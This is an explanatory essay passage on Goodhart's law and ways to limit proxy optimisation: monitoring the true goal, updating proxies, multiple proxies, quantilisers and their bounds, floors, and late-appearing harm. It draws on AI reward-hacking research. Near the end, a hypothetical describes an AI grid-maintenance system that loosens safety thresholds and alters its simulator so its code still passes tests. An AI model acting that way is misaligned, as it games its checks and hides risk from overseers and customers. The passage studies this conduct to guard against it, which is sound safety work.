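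This method doesn't guarantee an improvement, because G could fall from the first step. But it keeps the loss small if the planner learns of the decline quickly. If the society that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty gains 0.1 units of happiness a year, G peaks after about six years and falls below its starting value about four years later. A planner who discovers the decline within those four years can stop while G is still at or above its starting value. If happiness rises four times as fast, the planner has only about one year. The decline also accelerates. The first 0.4 units of happiness past the breaking point lower G by 0.6, and the next 0.2 units lower it by 1.1.

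Four years may not be long enough to detect a fall. Suppose the ministry has an independent annual estimate of G with a random error of 0.1. The difference between two such estimates has an error of about 0.14, so the ministry can be fairly sure of a decline only when it exceeds about 0.28. If G falls by 0.05 a year, that takes nearly six years, and fitting a trend to all the annual results shortens the wait only slightly. The estimate also has to be independent of the target, as Kentucky's federal test was, so a ministry trying to raise the life-satisfaction score can't use that score to check for damage.

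A ministry that sees a decline still has to work out its cause. Neth points out that G may be falling because of a natural disaster or someone else's actions, even while the policy is helping. An economic boom can also hide the damage a policy does. A comparison group helps with both problems, as Scotland did for the English waiting-time targets. Manheim suggests assigning different metrics to different groups at random, which would make such comparisons more reliable. Even a ministry that knows its policy is to blame may have legal or institutional reasons to continue. Neth also warns that it may not be possible to stop some AI systems.

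### Changing the proxy before it fails

A planner could replace each proxy while it still works, instead of waiting for a decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how fast the world can safely change between updates. If a proxy is reliable within some distance of the current state, the speed of change multiplied by the time between updates must not exceed that distance. A ministry that revises its index every four years can therefore change the world only a quarter as fast as one that revises it every year. This again assumes that the optimiser doesn't waste resources. If it does, the best guaranteed result is zero gain, which the planner gets by switching it off immediately.

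Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a method that reaches the best feasible state. At each update, the planner finds the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, meaning the good gained per unit of resources. The optimiser may trade only between those two, holding everything else constant. On the website described earlier, where G is the sum of four features whose squares can't add up to more than 100, the scarcest feature always has the highest sensitivity. The table shows what happens if the optimiser finishes each trade before the next update.

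| Step | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Trade revenue for diversity | 5.83 | 4 | 5.83 | 4 | 19.66 |
| Trade revenue for engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.83 | 4 | 19.83 |
| Trade diversity for well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

A fixed proxy that counts any three of the features would have ended at 17.3. But this method requires the designers to measure community well-being, which they had left out because it was so hard to measure. Neth objects that a planner who can measure every feature and its sensitivity has little need for a proxy. The objection is strong, although the method needs only the two extremes of the ranking, not exact weights. A ministry might know that people would gladly give up some income for more time with friends without knowing how much. Holding constant everything it wasn't currently trading would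 be much harder, especially features it couldn't measure.

### Using several proxies at once

A planner can also require that several proxies do well together. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies this approach to AI systems, training them against a set of plausible proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. Because no single measure determines the result, exploiting a flaw in one brings less benefit.

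The choice of proxies matters more than their number. If the website's designers use two proxies, revenue plus engagement and diversity plus well-being, and maximise whichever is lower, all four features end at 5 and G reaches its maximum of 20. If they instead use three proxies, each the sum of two features but none including well-being, maximising the lowest score drives well-being to zero and G ends at 17.3 again. The earlier proof about omitted features still applies, because resources taken from well-being could raise all three scores. More generally, Neth points out that a set of proxies can still miss whatever nobody can measure.

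Even a crude measure of a neglected feature can help. In Manheim's example, a school system that judges schools half on reading and half on arithmetic gives science, art and physical education a weight of zero. Counting the hours spent on art measures artistic education poorly, but it reduces the pressure to abolish art classes. Adding tests in more subjects helps less if pupils can cheat on all of them in the same way, and the tests take up more teaching time.

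### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, a method that doesn't require anyone to observe G while it runs. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts with a distribution of ordinary options, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction q. For example, a ministry with q = 0.05 would pick at random from the top 5 per cent of the programmes its officials normally propose.

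Let p(a) be the probability of option a under ordinary behaviour, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Discarding all but the best fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining option by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that option a does without its score reflecting it, where h is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all options gives

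expected harm = Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × h(a).

The last sum is the expected harm from ordinary behaviour. If it is 0.001 and q is 0.05, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. It reaches this limit only if all the harmful options are in the top 5 per cent. The limit holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful or why. Picking the best of 20 randomly drawn options has the same limit, because an option can't be picked unless it is among the 20.

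A quantiliser protects against rare errors better than a KL penalty does. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the probability of an extreme answer could rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred while the KL distance stayed small. A quantiliser with q = 0.05 could raise it to at most one in 50 million.

The drawback is a lower score. Suppose proxy scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that G equals the score minus the hidden harm, which averages 0.001 under ordinary behaviour.

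| Fraction q | Average score | Highest possible expected harm | Guaranteed average G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 0.00 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.02 | 2.04 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.10 | 2.57 |
| 0.003 | 3.05 | 0.33 | 2.72 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10.00 | −6.04 |

The guarantee is strongest when q is about 0.003 and becomes worthless if the ministry is much more selective. If ordinary programmes did 0.1 of hidden harm on average instead, the ministry would get the best guarantee by choosing from about the top fifth. So the ministry must estimate ordinary harm to choose q well, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the expected error or decide what risk is acceptable. Still, estimating the harm of familiar programmes is much easier than locating the breaking point of an untried policy, because the ministry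 can study its own past.

An agent loses little by passing over the top-scoring option when good options are plentiful. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that picks at random among the states scoring above a threshold. Suppose 10,000 options have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is worth its score except one, which scores 1 and is worth nothing. A maximiser may well pick the worthless one. An agent that picks at random from those above 0.99 has about a 1 per cent chance of picking it, and gets at least 0.98 on average. But if only one programme in a million would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.05, which picks at random from the top 5 per cent, would almost certainly miss it.

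Cross and colleagues favour such designs because even a strict test before release can pass a catastrophic proxy. However, the guarantee holds only under several conditions.

The bound assumed that h is never negative, so the proxy may overrate options but never underrates them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also allows some options to have hidden benefits of up to c. If hidden harms exceed hidden benefits by k on average, the limit on the quantiliser's net harm rises from k/q to k/q + (1 − q)c/q. With k = 0.001, q = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the limit rises from 0.02 to 1.92. Hidden benefits may make ordinary behaviour look almost harmless by offsetting its harms, and selection could remove those benefits and keep the harms. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be of any size, only imitating ordinary behaviour has a guarantee.

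Carey also compared quantilisers with imitation and full optimisation in three simulated tasks. One was a video pinball game in which a player can accumulate points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Full optimisation exploited the proxy in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilisers. A quantiliser did much better than imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The theory assumes that the system knows the ordinary distribution exactly, but these systems had to learn it from a few hundred to a few thousand human demonstrations.

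Repeated choices are another weakness. Ten choices in a row, each from the top 5 per cent, can make a particular sequence up to 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) times as likely. This matters when harm depends on the whole sequence. Moving a family once for a better job may do little damage, but moving them every year could leave them without friends. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but only by assuming the harms are independent.

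A quantiliser also gives little protection when the proxy's worst error concerns something common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the general problem with two proxies that have the same largest error, 0.9. The true reward starts at 0.31. Optimising the proxy that overrates rare, poor outputs raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. Optimising the proxy that overrates a common output lowers the true reward from the start, and it ends at 0.04 even when the method has a limited range of adjustments. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes, reducing optimisation pressure doesn't repair an unreliable measure. Watching the direction of G would work better when the error concerns something common, because the decline begins immediately.

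### Metrics that are harder to exploit

A ministry that announces its measure tells officials what to manipulate. Manheim considers several ways to make manipulation harder, each with a drawback. Keeping the measure secret works for exam questions, but people gradually infer what it contains, so secrecy works best if the ministry uses each measure once. Choosing the measure after people have acted keeps them from preparing for it, but lets whoever chooses reward their friends. The ministry can reduce that risk by announcing a list of components in advance and having an independent body decide afterwards which to count. Random weights reduce the gain from manipulation, but they can seem unfair and weaken the incentive to do good work. These drawbacks are more serious for governments, which owe the public more fairness and openness than private companies do.

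Human judgement can supplement the numbers, although officials may then flatter the judges. Before adopting a measure, it also helps to ask how each person affected could exploit it. A ministry that had done this with its satisfaction survey would probably have foreseen officials dropping unhappy households from the sample.

Rewarding people for reaching a fixed standard, rather than for scoring as high as possible, directly reduces the pressure. But people have little reason to do better once they reach the standard, and those below it may still cheat.

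Floors apply the same idea to what the measure leaves out. In Neth's example, the floor of zero on beauty already protects the society that starts at (2, 2). A government could set a higher floor by law. If the society starts at (3, 3) and beauty may not fall below 2, maximising happiness leaves G at its starting value of 6. With a floor of 3, G rises to about 6.6. To enforce a floor, the government has to check whether each feature is above a threshold, but it doesn't need to know how much one feature is worth in terms of another.

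If every feature that matters has a floor at today's level, G can't fall, because G rises with every feature. But the society may then be unable to improve. A society that has used all its resources to get 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty can't add happiness without giving up some beauty. A floor of 4 on beauty would keep G at 6, while a floor of 3 would allow it to reach 6.6. Floors can also become targets. Manheim reports that when regulators limited airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Similarly, if a government guarantees everyone two free evenings a week, employers might come to treat two as the normal number.

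### Harm that appears too late

Floors and quantilisers are most valuable when people would discover the harm too late to prevent it. The study of Texas schools found that pressure to reach a higher rating lowered some pupils' earnings at 25. If a pupil is affected at 15, that loss can't be measured for ten years, and by then ten more year groups have been through the same schools. Ending the policy at that point protects future pupils but doesn't make up for the education that earlier ones missed. At Bristol Eye Hospital, stopping could not restore the sight that patients had lost.

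Manheim cites a report on automated vehicles that distinguishes leading measures, which give early signs, from lagging ones, which record the outcome itself more precisely but may arrive too late. For a school, early signs might include how many pupils drop a subject or stop attending. These are proxies too, and they can mislead if they don't share a cause with the outcome. They are more trustworthy when nobody is rewarded for improving them. Manheim compares such measures to the noise of a car engine, which can reveal that something is wrong without revealing what. He recommends setting review dates in advance and deciding which events would trigger an earlier review.

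Some harm consists entirely of added risk, which can rise for years without affecting outcomes. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores higher when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Suppose this raises the annual chance of a catastrophic blackout from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Customers are worse off in expectation from the first day, but they have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophic blackout in the next ten years. Because there are also fewer outages, anyone judging the policy by its results would conclude that it was working. To detect the added risk, an inspector would have to examine the thresholds themselves.

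A quantiliser can't make a rare action common, so it would help here if engineers almost never loosen those thresholds, but much less if they already do so routinely. The argument for fixing a limit on optimisation in advance is also strongest for harms like this, because such a limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing a decline. But Marklund and colleagues point out that limiting a system's capabilities also limits the good it can do, and suggest that a system might instead keep learning people's preferences while it operates. That could correct a mistake people can recognise, but the grid's customers would probably report being pleased with the service until the blackout.
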